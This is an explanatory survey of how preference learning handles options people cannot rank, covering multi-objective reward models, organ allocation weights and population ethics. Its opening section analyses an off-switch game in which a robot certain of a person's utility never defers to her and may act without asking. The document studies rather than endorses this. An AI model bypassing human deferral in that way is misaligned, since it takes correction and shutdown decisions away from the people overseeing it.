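Benavoli and colleagues apply the lemma to a game between a person and a robot assistant, adapted from work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors. The robot has found a possible change to the status quo. It can make the change, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the change or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from her past choices.

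Suppose the robot is certain that the change is worth 6 to her and the status quo is worth 5, but expects her to choose correctly only 80% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8, so it does better to act at once. Their Proposition 1 generalises this:

- If the robot is certain of her utility and she makes random errors, deferring is never optimal.
- If the robot is certain and she makes no errors, deferring is as good as the robot's best alternative.
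- If the robot is uncertain and she makes no errors, deferring is always optimal, because her decision draws on knowledge that the robot lacks.
- If the robot is uncertain and she makes errors, it depends on how large the uncertainty and the errors are.

A rational person who has to choose between options she can't rank appears to make random errors (Lemma 4). A robot that is certain of her utility will therefore never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current way of collecting preference data is "flawed from the start".

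The certainty in this argument has some basis in practice. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) notes that standard training produces a single best estimate of a reward model's parameters, with no measure of its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot with a single best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. This suggests that representing uncertainty would help even if people still had to choose every time. The result applies only indirectly to chatbots, since a reward model helps train a chatbot but doesn't itself decide whether to defer.

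### What allowing incomparability restores

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that two options are incomparable, and having the robot learn her two utilities separately. Each action then has a pair of expected payoffs, and the robot rules out an action only if another dominates it. According to their Proposition 5, if she is rational, deferring is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the robot is certain and she makes real errors, deferring is still dominated. So the remedy removes only the apparent errors that forced choices create.

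"Never dominated" is a weaker guarantee than "optimal". If the change would save more life-years but make access less fair, neither acting nor deferring dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot would remain undecided and take no action. But a robot that followed the rule of maximization could take any action that wasn't worse than another, so it could make the change without asking.

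The claim about an uncertain robot also seems to need another condition. Suppose the robot knows that a change would raise one of the manager's utilities by 4 points and lower the other by 2, but considers each equally likely to be the one that rises. The manager would refuse the change either way, because in this version of the game she keeps the status quo unless the change is better on both utilities, so deferring to her gains nothing. Making the change at once raises the expected value of each utility by 1 point, so it dominates deferring. Lederman's coin toss between two fruit swaps, neither of which the consumer wants, raises the same problem. The published proof compares expected payoffs one utility at a time, as if deferring could never make either lower than acting at once would, but it does so whenever the manager refuses a change that would have raised that utility.

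The results also assume that the robot learns by Bayesian updating and maximises expected utility, that the model's statistical assumptions are common knowledge, and that the person reports her preferences honestly. Proposition 1 further assumes that communication carries no penalty. If it does carry one, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational.

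### What a choice reveals about values

Wang raises a related difficulty that doesn't depend on any model of a robot, and calls it the *unreliability problem*. Suppose someone choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona picks Lisbon. He may have preferred it from the start, he may have been unable to rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily, or he may have found the choice hard at first and then come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about what he wanted. The record of his choice is the same in all three cases, but training on it reliably captures his values only if he had a preference to begin with.

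Asking him several times might not separate these cases, because he might always break deadlocks the same way, and a preference he formed by deliberating might be as stable as one he had all along. Wang also doubts that a separate label for incommensurable options would solve the problem. Most people would need to learn to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, and a small group of trained experts would not represent everyone else. The experiments in which people used "I don't know" and "exactly the same" for different pairs suggest that distinguishing incommensurability from indifference, at least, is easier than Wang thinks.

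### When one score is good enough

A defender of the standard method can accept most of this and still think one score per reply is adequate for ordinary use. In many comparisons, only one reply is wrong, rude or off the point. Raters will mostly agree about such pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent their choices well. If neither reply is better, it may not matter which one a chatbot gives. Wang himself says that picking arbitrarily seems entirely appropriate in the case of the two cities. He adds that people have long let conventional software choose for them without requiring it to recognise incommensurability, and that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice back to the driver. A single score also protects against the money pump, since it produces a complete and transitive ranking.

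This defence works best when little depends on the choice and the user can easily ask for something else. Someone who wanted a sad poem about the sea and got a funny one loses little. The defence is weaker for the hospital. If raters were evenly split between A and B, a chatbot that recommended each about half the time would at least reflect the split. The chatbot in the worked example might recommend B to nearly every hospital that asked, and those hospitals could all end up favouring fair access over life-years because of how engineers fitted three numbers. Their managers would also have no sign that the raters had been unable to choose.

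## Learning methods that let people say two options cannot be ranked

A hospital manager could learn that raters were unable to rank the two programmes if the raters had a label for this and the reward model kept it. Drago and colleagues propose such a method, which they call *comparison-based reinforcement learning*. A rater sees two trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did, and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" here means only that the rater finds neither trajectory better and doesn't find them equal.

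Each trajectory gets a separate utility for each criterion instead of one overall score. Engineers have to know how many criteria there are and tell raters what they are, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. Raters give each pair of trajectories a single label rather than scoring each criterion, and the training procedure estimates the utilities from these labels.

### Four scores instead of one

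A formula has to link the utilities to the labels, as the Bradley-Terry model links a single score to choices. Drago and colleagues first list the conditions this formula should meet. The most likely label should be "better" when the first option is far ahead on every criterion, "worse" when it is far behind on every criterion, "equally good" when the differences approach zero, and "incomparable" when the first option is far ahead on some criteria and equally far behind on the others.

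Their *multi-objective Bradley-Terry model* gives each label a score. With two criteria, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's leads over the second. The scores are:

- *better*: (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- *worse*: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- *equally good*: α
- *incomparable*: γ·|d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β

The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four labels. α and β describe how readily the rater says "equally good" and "incomparable", respectively, in general. The *conflict sensitivity*, γ, determines how much the score for "incomparable" rises as the two leads move apart. With only one criterion and no "incomparable" label, the model reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

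The table shows the results when α is 0.5 and β is 0.

| Leads (d₁, d₂) | γ | Better | Worse | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 88% | under 1% | 7% | 4% |
| (3, −3) | 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| (100, −1) | 1 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |
| (100, −1) | 0.5 | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| (4, 0) | 1 | 28% | under 1% | 6% | 65% |
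| (4, 0) | 0.5 | 56% | 1% | 12% | 31% |

The first two rows are what we would hope for. An option that is ahead on both criteria is probably better, and if each option is ahead on one criterion by the same amount, the two are probably incomparable.

This model can also represent the pattern in the small-improvement argument, which a single score could not. Suppose each point on the hospital's two scales is worth 10 units of utility and γ is 0.5. A+ then leads A by 5 units on one scale and ties with it on the other, and the model predicts "better" 62% of the time. Against B, A+ leads by 45 units on the first scale and trails by 40 on the second, while A leads by 40 and trails by 40. For both of these pairs, the model predicts "incomparable" more than 99% of the time, without having to put B between A and A+.

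The model still contains a complete ranking, because it adds the two leads together. When a rater states a preference, the odds of "better" against "worse" are exactly those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum. Engineers who trained a chatbot to maximise this sum would again be using one number per reply, and would gain nothing from the extra label.

### What the conflict sensitivity decides

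In the third row of the table, the first option leads by 100 units on one criterion and trails by 1 unit on the other. Most people would call it better, but with a γ of 1 the model predicts that they will almost certainly call the pair incomparable. With a γ of 0.5, it predicts "better" instead. The requirements allow either answer because they cover only conflicts in which the leads are equally large.

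We can find the dividing line by comparing the scores for "better" and "incomparable". If the first option is ahead by a on one criterion and behind by b on the other, and β is 0, then "better" has the higher score when

(a − b) / (a + b) > √2·γ.

With a γ of 0.5, the gain must be more than about 5.8 times the loss. With a γ of about 0.14, it must be more than 1.5 times the loss, which is the condition for one hospital programme to beat the other at every permissible weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If γ is above about 0.71, no gain is large enough. So for given utilities, γ works much like the range of permissible weights, in that it determines how large the gain must be relative to the loss before the conflict counts as a clear preference in the model.

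A high γ can also make "incomparable" the most likely label when one option dominates. In the fifth row, the first option dominates because it is 4 units ahead on one criterion and level on the other, yet the model's most likely label is "incomparable". The score for that label depends on how much the differences on the two criteria vary in size, not on whether they favor different options. Drago and colleagues show that with two criteria, γ must be below about 0.71 for "better" to always be more likely than "incomparable" when one option dominates. With three criteria, γ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value satisfies both this condition and their original requirements.

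Engineers can't learn γ from the labels alone, because doubling γ and halving the distance between each pair's two leads, without changing their sum, leaves every probability the same. For example, leads of 100 and −1 with a γ of 0.5 give the same predictions as leads of 74.75 and 24.25 with a γ of 1, even though the criteria conflict in the first case and the first option dominates in the second. Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ before training. An engineer with reliable scores for each criterion could estimate γ, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody has such scores.

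### Why a Pareto front does not show where the gaps are

Once a system has separate utilities, engineers can look for its *Pareto front*, the set of available options that no other available option dominates. This is often useful because it removes options that nobody has a reason to choose. The front might also seem to identify the incommensurable options, since any two options on it each beat the other on some criterion, unless they are equal on all of them.

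Wang points out that two options can both be on the Pareto front even when one is clearly better. His example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake is better in one respect, so neither option dominates, but the choice isn't hard. In the hospital's case, a stronger version of programme A, with 10.5 for life-years and 4 for fair access, does not dominate B, which scores 4 and 8. If these were the only options, both would be on the front, even though the stronger A is better at every permissible weight.

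A Pareto front can also contain options that are equally good. If a point of fair access were worth exactly one point of life-years, A and B would be tied even though neither dominates the other. Economists draw *indifference curves* through bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally, and moving along such a curve means giving up some of one good to get more of another.

The front can also leave out incommensurable options, because whether an option is on it depends on what else is available. If a third programme scored 9 on both criteria, it would dominate A and B and remove them from the front. A and B would still be incommensurable, since that depends only on how they compare with each other.

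To find the gaps, an algorithm therefore needs information about which trade-offs between the criteria are acceptable, as well as a list of the criteria and a test for dominance. In the model with four labels, this information comes from the raters' use of "better" and "incomparable" for pairs in which the criteria conflict, so it matters that γ and the utilities can't be separated.

### What the labels can recover

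Training adjusts the utilities to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the labels. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the loss is a convex function of the difference in score. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that always moves downhill won't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model that meets their requirements has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for all four labels.

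A model can fit a pair labelled "incomparable" in two opposite ways, because the label doesn't reveal which option is ahead on which criterion. It can put the first option ahead on life-years and behind on fair access, or the other way round. Halfway between these solutions, the options are level on both criteria and "equally good" should be the most likely label, so the model fits "incomparable" less well there. When training has many such pairs to fit together, it may settle on the wrong solution, because reaching the right one would require passing through a worse fit.

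If training finds the best fit, more data brings the model's predictions closer to the rater's behaviour. If it stops at a local optimum, the bound on its error includes an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with the share of pairs the rater labels "incomparable". Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit for two criteria by solving a limited number of convex problems, but they have no efficient procedure for three.

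Even a perfect fit doesn't fully determine the utilities. The labels determine the sum of the utilities if raters compare a varied enough set of pairs. With two criteria, they also determine the separate utilities, except for which criterion is which and how strongly the criteria conflict. Someone could probably tell by inspection which of the learned criteria was life-years. With three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the labels equally well, and a learned criterion may be a blend of several real ones.

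What engineers ultimately want is a good *policy*, a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Suppose that the learned model exactly reproduces the rater's label probabilities, and that engineers did not set γ below its true value. Drago and colleagues then show the following:

- The policies that are best for the equally weighted sum of the learned criteria are also best for the equally weighted sum of the real ones.
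- With two criteria, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned criteria is also best for some weighting of the real ones.
- With three criteria, policies for nearly equal weights are on the real Pareto front, but policies for more uneven weights may be only approximately so.
- With more criteria, the guarantee covers only weights close to equal, and this region shrinks as their number grows.

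Engineers may still miss some worthwhile policies. If the true γ is 0.25 and they set it to 0.5, putting all the weight on one of the two learned criteria is equivalent to weighting the real criteria 75% and 25%. They would therefore miss a policy that was best only for people who put 90% of the weight on life-years.

Some other methods have raters judge which reply is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful. These separate judgments don't show how to trade one criterion off against the other. Another method gives raters weights for the criteria and has them choose the better option under those weights. This gives engineers the information that overall comparisons leave out, but the weights may not be the raters' own.

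### The GridWorld example

Drago and colleagues illustrate their theory with an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps. The two basic criteria are reaching the bottom-right cell and staying near the top row. A version with three criteria adds keeping away from two obstacles. Spending more time in the bottom corner leaves the agent less time at the top, so in many pairs of trajectories, each is better on a different criterion.

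In each of ten runs, a simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs. With two criteria, training recovered the rewards for the target almost exactly and recovered the pattern of rewards for the top row. With three criteria, training produced the kind of blending that the theory predicts. The penalties for approaching obstacles also appeared in the other two criteria, and the "top row" criterion gave a positive reward in the bottom-right cell.

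The example favoured the method because the simulated expert chose its labels using the same formula that the learner was fitting, and Drago and colleagues gave the learner the correct γ. They leave a thorough evaluation, including experts who don't follow the model, for future work. No human rater or language model took part, so it is unknown whether people's use of "incomparable" follows anything like the proposed formula. The guarantees are also weakest with more than two or three criteria, and chatbot replies are likely to involve that many, such as accuracy, tone, safety and brevity.

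### Reward models that must agree

Building on the idea of permissible rankings, Wang suggests giving an AI agent several reward models, each with slightly different weights on the same objectives. The agent would prefer an option if all the models ranked it higher, be indifferent if they all gave the options the same score, and treat the choice as hard if their rankings differed.

Engineers often combine several models by voting or averaging their outputs, but either method would produce a winner here and hide the disagreement. Wang's proposal requires unanimity. Three models that weighted life-years at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would disagree about A and B. They would still disagree if A's life-years score rose from 8 to 8.5, because the first model would still rank B higher, but they would all rank A higher if its score rose to 10.5. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test and,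 unlike a Pareto front, can rank the 10.5 version of A above B.

Wang presents this only as a concept and says he has not tested whether it is technically feasible. The main difficulty is where the weights would come from. Ten reward models trained on the forced choices in the previous section's example would probably all rank B below A+ but above A, although raters had no preference between A and B. Training each model on a different sample of the data might make them disagree, but much of that disagreement would come from having too little data and would tend to disappear with more, unlike disagreement between permissible rankings.

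Engineers would have to choose the weights in some other way, and their choice would determine how many gaps the agent finds. A single weighting produces no gaps. If the ensemble includes every possible weighting, the models agree only when one option is at least as good on every criterion, so the agent would classify the choice between the Holocaust and the cake as hard. The range of weights raises the same question as γ in the model with four labels, but people can at least discuss a range of weights directly, for example by asking whether anyone could reasonably value a point of fair access at three points of life-years.

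Wang distinguishes his proposal from *robust optimisation*, in which engineers look for a decision that works well across a range of possible weights. That method assumes there is a correct weight that nobody knows, while the ensemble assumes that several weights are permissible and no single one is correct. The calculations may look similar, but investigating a disagreement further makes sense only if there is a correct weight to find, because more information can't settle a choice between permissible weights.

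### Partial rankings with a single reward

A learning method can accept incomplete rankings from people and still produce a complete ranking of its own. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) introduce a framework called reward-rational partial orderings, and an algorithm based on it, LEOPARD, so that an agent can learn from several kinds of feedback at once, such as comparisons, examples of good behaviour and examples of failure.

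They turn each piece of feedback into a partial ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked. For instance, all the good examples rank above the agent's own attempts, and those attempts rank above all the failures, but the good examples need not be ranked against each other. For each item x in the ranking, the model predicts the chance that someone would choose x from a set containing x and everything ranked below it:

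e^(R(x)) / (e^(R(x)) + the sum of e^(R(y)) for every y ranked below x)

Here R is the reward, and the full formula also multiplies it by a number for how reliable the feedback is. If a person hasn't ranked x and y against each other, neither appears in the formula for the other.

R is still a single number. If the hospital manager ranked A+ above A and left B unranked, LEOPARD would learn to give A+ a higher reward than A. It would also give B a reward that depended on other feedback and on how the model generalises. Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is low enough, the learned reward never contradicts the ranking people gave. But it also ranks the pairs they left unranked. Leaving an incommensurable pair unranked has the same effect as dropping it from the data.

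That limitation is acceptable given what LEOPARD is for. In four simulated environments, including a lunar lander and a running robot, it did better than two existing methods at learning from preferences and good examples together. Brown and colleagues generated the preferences and rankings from a known reward function, so a complete ranking always existed for LEOPARD to recover. They suggest using it for language models but did not test this. The experiments show that LEOPARD can combine different kinds of feedback, but they give no evidence about people who can't rank their options.

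### Can raters tell "cannot rank" from "equal" and "unsure"?

A reward model that allows for incomparable pairs is useful only if raters apply the label "incomparable" to the right pairs. Drago and colleagues distinguish raters who use the label because the criteria conflict from those who use it because they lack information, face an ambiguous question or are reasoning badly. Their method assumes the first reason. The parameter β can allow for a rater who uses the label a little too often across all pairs, but not for one who uses it mainly when a subject is unfamiliar.

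Suppose raters call programmes A and B incomparable because they don't know how B affects poorer patients. To fit that label, the model would widen A's lead on one utility and B's lead on another. It would represent missing information as a conflict between life-years and fair access, and more labels from equally uninformed raters would reinforce the mistake.

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether someone hesitates because two options are tied or because they conflict. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, which found that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict, and a 1997 study by Ravi Dhar, which found the same when the options are similarly attractive. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that, for most people who deferred, incomplete preferences explain their behaviour better than standard rational choice does. That is a reason to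 take hesitation seriously, but a button marked "no preference" would still record ties and conflicts as the same answer. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) points out that it isn't obvious how to separate indifference from indecision using data on decisions.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as indifferent when she has little reason to favour either option and conflicted when she has strong reasons on both sides, with a threshold for where each state begins. A forced choice doesn't show whether she was in either state. It can also distort what a learner infers about her priorities if she settles her indecision in a way the learner doesn't expect. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that, when learning from pairwise comparisons in general, binary answers alone can't support decisions that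 depend on what a disagreement means. It also cautions that not every refusal to pick a side reflects incomparability.

Some researchers already offer raters more than two answers, but these don't always include one for responses that cannot be ranked. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose either response, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge". These options suited the task, which was mainly to check responses against a correct answer. But a rater who thought two good replies about the hospital had incommensurable merits would have to call them a tie or say she couldn't judge them, and neither would be accurate.

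To separate the cases, raters would need at least these answers in addition to "the first is better" and "the second is better":

- The two are equally good, so a slight improvement to either would make it the better one.
- Neither is better and they are not equally good, so a slight improvement might not settle it.
- I don't know enough to compare them.

"Both are bad" should be a separate question, because two bad replies can be ranked, tied or incommensurable just as two good ones can.

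The experiments on gambles suggest that people can tell "cannot rank" from "equal". "Cannot rank" is harder to separate from "unsure", because participants also gave that answer when they lacked information.

Engineers could check the labels on a sample of pairs instead of relying on raters' understanding of the definitions. After a rater calls two replies equal or unrankable, they could show her a slightly improved version of one. If she prefers the improved version to the other reply, the original pair may have been tied. If she still prefers neither, that is evidence against a tie. To check for missing information, they could tell her the relevant facts and ask again. If she still can't rank the replies after both checks, that is fairly good evidence of a gap in her preferences, although she might still be unsure how much weight the criteria deserve.

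Offering a "cannot rank" answer can also change how people or machines respond to pairs they could have ranked. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models incomplete rankings and asked them to compare pairs of options. When a version of Claude answered freely, it often picked a winner for pairs that the ranking left open. Multiple-choice answers that included "can't decide" made it do this less often, but also led it away from the correct answer for some pairs that the ranking settled. Human raters might likewise use "cannot rank" to avoid the effort of a difficult comparison. Including pairs in which one option plainly dominates the other would show how often raters or models give this answer when a ranking is possible.

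## Whether the complex choices facing AI systems have a best option

Raters may be unable to rank two options because neither is better, or because the options are too complicated for them to judge. Organ allocation and driving are useful cases because people already leave these decisions to software, and someone had to specify exactly how much of one aim the software should give up for another.

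### Who gets the liver

When a deceased donor's liver becomes available in the United States, the transplant network ranks the waiting patients by a fixed set of rules and offers the liver to each in turn until someone accepts. If the sickest patient is far away, the rules have to weigh her need against a longer journey, which costs more and may damage the organ.

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated seven families of rules using records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011. Some rules divide the country into districts and others draw circles around the donor's hospital. In one family, most patients get the score

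urgency − λ × distance,

where urgency is a standard measure of how ill the patient is and λ is how many points of urgency a mile is worth. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 500 miles away, while another has an urgency of 28 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, they score 30 and 27.5, so the distant patient comes first. If λ is 0.02, they score 25 and 27, and the nearer patient does.

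Once someone has set λ, the software can rank any two of these patients (listing time breaks ties). Any gap is in the choice of λ, which Wang calls a "second-order question". For each rule, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded the number of deaths, how far the organs travelled, how many went by air, and how much the typical patient's urgency at transplant varied between areas. They left policymakers to decide which combination was best.

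Simulations can't settle that decision. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (Cafarella and McDermott, 2023) gives an illustration in which increasing the weight on urgency by 10% reduces the number of patients who die waiting or become too sick for a transplant by 15%, but increases the median distance organs travel by 25%. Someone who knew that these figures were exactly right could still wonder whether to make the change.

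The network has not settled on a score of this kind for livers. In February 2020 it introduced a system of circles around donor hospitals, which critics said ignored how many people live inside each circle, according to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*. A committee then worked on a weighted score, but its chair reported in July 2025 that the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, had ordered a pause (minutes, OPTN 2025).

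### A weighted score in use

Lung transplant patients have been ranked by a weighted score since March 2023. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe how they helped design it. They say people usually agree on which factors to include, but the weights are "a central point of debate", partly because the factors measure very different things in different units.

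HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the original weights: 25% each for expected survival without a transplant, expected survival after one, and access for children and past living donors; 15% for patients who are biologically hard to match; and 10% for the ease of getting the organ to the patient. Surveys of people's priorities helped set some of these weights. Valapour and co-authors report that such surveys produced 15% for biology and 20% for access, but the final policy gave access 25%.

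In November 2025, after a rise in organs going to patients out of turn, the network's board raised the weight on ease of placement from 10% to 15% and cut the others in proportion. This raised its weight relative to all the others combined by 59%, from 10/90 to 15/85. Under the old weights, a patient with 2 of the 10 points for placement and 50 of the other 90 ranked above a patient with 5 points for placement and 46 of the others, by 52 to 51. Under the new weights, the second patient would lead by about 50.9 to 50.2 if nothing else about the scoring had changed.

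Several doctors and patients who commented on the change said that the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed it. Their dispute with the board doesn't prove that there is a gap, because many of them predicted that more people would die waiting, which is a claim about facts. But the software ranked a patient first for every lung both before and after the vote, and people chose the weights that determined which patient that was.

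### The cost function of a self-driving car

A self-driving car makes trade-offs far more often. Wang describes how its planning software repeatedly compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, staying in the centre of the lane and energy use. A car passing a cyclist might leave more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some of the risk to its own passengers. The weights determine how far it moves over.

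Engineers set these weights by testing them in scenarios. Many studies look for ranges of weights with which a car drives reliably, but that is a different standard from distributing risk fairly. Wang says nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgment. Some people nevertheless think the main ethical questions about self-driving cars concern how they distribute small risks on ordinary journeys, rather than rare emergencies.

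### Does complexity produce gaps?

Simple arithmetic suggests that gaps in the ranking should be common when many criteria matter. Suppose two options differ on d criteria, and each option is equally likely to lead on any criterion, independently of the others. Each option then leads on all of them with probability (1/2)^d, so one dominates the other with probability 2^(1−d). This is 50% for two criteria, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten.

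Dominance is too strict a test, however, because an option can be better without leading on everything. Suppose instead that reasonable people may give each criterion any weight from 0.8 to 1.2, and may choose each weight separately. If xᵢ is the first option's lead on criterion i, the first option is better at every permissible weighting when

Σxᵢ > 0.2 × Σ|xᵢ|.

The left side is one option's overall lead when all the weights are equal. The right side is the most that changing the weights can reduce that lead, which happens when the criteria on which the option leads count for 20% less and the others count for 20% more. If neither option leads by that much, there is a gap. The table gives the probability of a gap when the leads follow a normal distribution. These figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured from real choices.

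| Number of criteria | Gap, if leads are independent | Gap, if leads have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 22% | 10% |
| 25 | 57% | 12% |
| 100 | 89% | 13% |

When the criteria are independent, leads in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the typical overall lead grows only with the square root of the number of criteria, d. It rises from about 2 with four criteria to 10 with a hundred. The amount that the weights can subtract from this lead grows in proportion to d, from about 0.6 to 16 over the same range.

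The last column shows how much these results depend on the criteria being independent. If an option that is ahead on one criterion tends to be ahead on the others too, adding criteria hardly increases the number of gaps. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the probability of a gap with a hundred criteria from 89% to about 36%. A single overwhelming stake also makes gaps less likely. If one option leads by 50 on one of the hundred criteria, while leads on the others are typically about 1, the probability of a gap is only about 1%. So a choice that involves dozens of considerations may still be easy if one of them matters far more than the rest.

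Criteria often conflict in the choices that people find difficult, because someone has already removed the options that were worse in every respect. With two independent criteria, removing the pairs in which one option dominates raises the probability of a gap from 13% to 25%.

The calculation also assumes that people may vary every weight separately, including in whatever combination most hurts the leading option. Someone might instead think that only a few overall outlooks are reasonable. Even with a hundred independent criteria, two random weightings from the same range would disagree about only 5% of pairs. Complexity therefore makes gaps common only if the criteria are largely independent and reasonable people have a lot of freedom in weighing them.

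### Many options on one dial

A choice can have a best option even when two of its options can't be ranked against each other, because a third may be better than both. But when policymakers set something like λ, they choose from a continuous range, which makes a best option less likely.

Suppose that sharing livers up to t hundred miles away produces 20t − t² points of benefit for patients and 10t points of cost. If both count equally, the best limit is 500 miles. If the benefit may count for up to 20% less or 20% more, the best limit ranges from 375 to about 583 miles, depending on the weight. A limit of 200 miles is worse than 375 at every permissible weight, and 800 is worse than 583. But each limit between 375 and 583 is best at exactly one permissible weight, so none is best at all of them. Narrowing the range of weights would narrow the range of limits, but only a single permissible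 weight would leave a single best limit.

(A real dial might have a natural stopping point. If all the large transplant centres were within 400 miles, extending the limit a little further would achieve nothing, and 400 could come first at many weights.)

### Do gaps block alignment?

Wang argues that such gaps obstruct many ways of aligning an AI agent with human values, and calls this the *blockage problem*. Suppose all the experts agree, with complete certainty, on which values matter, how to combine them, and which precise sets of weights are acceptable. If several sets are acceptable, the experts will agree that some choices are hard. An agent with only one set of weights will never find a choice hard, so it doesn't share their view. Wang thinks a few moral theories avoid the problem, such as pure utilitarianism and theories that give one principle absolute priority over another.

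The example shows that a single weighted sum can't represent what these experts believe, but it's less clear that the example rules out anything else. If the agent uses one of the acceptable sets of weights, the option it picks comes first in at least one permissible ranking. No alternative is then ahead in all of them, so none is better. The experts couldn't object to the agent's choice, though they could object if it told people that this was the only acceptable one.

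The complaint is stronger when the agent makes the same kind of choice many times. If it always uses the same value of λ, patients who live far from most donors could lose every close contest, even though other values are just as reasonable. The same group would then bear the burden each time, although none of the individual rankings would be a mistake.

The exemption for utilitarianism also seems too generous. A utilitarian avoids gaps only if people's well-being can be completely ranked, but the legal and musical careers are supposed to be incommensurable even for a single person. Wang's argument also assumes that no precise weights are correct. Wang mentions the rival view, that hard cases are due only to ignorance, but rejects it without argument, so the blockage problem gives people who hold that view no reason to abandon it.

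### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly against aligning AI with any fixed statement of human values. The argument starts from Isaiah Berlin's claim that basic values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, Spizzirri argues, searching for the correct weights cannot solve the problem, because "there is no right weighting to know".

A system that keeps the values separate can find all the undominated options, but it still has to act on one of them. It must then weight the values after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, and asking would be impractical for a system that makes many decisions. Written principles have the same problem. Spizzirri says that an instruction to a chatbot to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two aims without resolving it.

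The argument's step from values to options is too quick, because options that serve different values can still have a clear order, as earlier examples showed. Spizzirri's main example is a system that moderates online posts and has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Those values do conflict, but removing a credible death threat is the right choice under every reasonable weighting of them. Even if no single weighting is right, many can still be wrong. If all the reasonable weightings lead to the same verdict on most posts, the trap affects only the rest.

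Spizzirri also says that a system that picks arbitrarily can no longer claim to be aligned. This is true if it picks from all the undominated options, since some of those may be clearly worse than others. But if it picks only from options that no alternative beats at every permissible weighting, it respects every ranking that reasonable people share.

The trap has two parts besides incommensurability. Data about what people choose can't by itself establish what they ought to choose, and an AI system may change the world so much that the words in its instructions no longer fit. Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each part runs into one of the others. Keeping objectives separate, for example, still requires someone to say how important each one is, and data about choices can't settle that. The lung score seems to support this, because policymakers who had a survey figure for patient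 access still had to decide whether to use it.

Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. On this account, a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to what it governs. Frequent revision would clearly help with new facts and with words whose meaning shifts, but it is less obvious how it would help with incommensurability. If two liver policies are incommensurable, a committee that reconsiders λ every month will face the same pair each time.

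### Gaps that more of something cannot close

In the hospital example, programme A became better than B once its life-years score passed 10. With any fixed range of positive weights, a large enough lead on one criterion always closes the gap in the ranking. Some philosophers' views require gaps that no lead on a single criterion can close.

They need them to answer an argument by Derek Parfit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it starts with a population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives. In the next population, there are many more people, each slightly worse off, and this seems better overall. Repeating the step many times leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If each population is better than the one before, then by transitivity the last is better than the first. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Arguments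 that reach a surprising result through many small steps like these are called *spectrum arguments*.

The chain breaks if at least one population isn't better than the one before it. The loss in quality is so small that it is hard to believe this population is worse, and easier to say that the two are incommensurable. Parfit, Chang, and Hájek and Rabinowicz have used some version of this reply.

But if adding more people to the larger population eventually made it better, that even larger population could serve as the next step in the argument, and the chain would continue. So the gap must persist however many people we add. The encyclopedia credits this requirement to Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) and Chang (2022).

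This fits poorly with the usual picture of parity, in which a large enough change makes one option better than the other. Chang admits that persistent parity is generally implausible. Two careers may be on a par, but one will be better if its salary rises enough. She suggests that populations in a spectrum may be an exception.

Permissible rankings can show what such an exception would require. Let the first population have ten billion people with a quality of life of 100, and the second have n people with a quality of life of 99. On one permissible ranking, only total well-being matters, so the second population is better whenever n is above about 10.1 billion. On another, no number of lives below 100 can make up for the loss of ten billion lives at 100. The two rankings disagree for every n above about 10.1 billion, so no increase in n makes the second population better on both.

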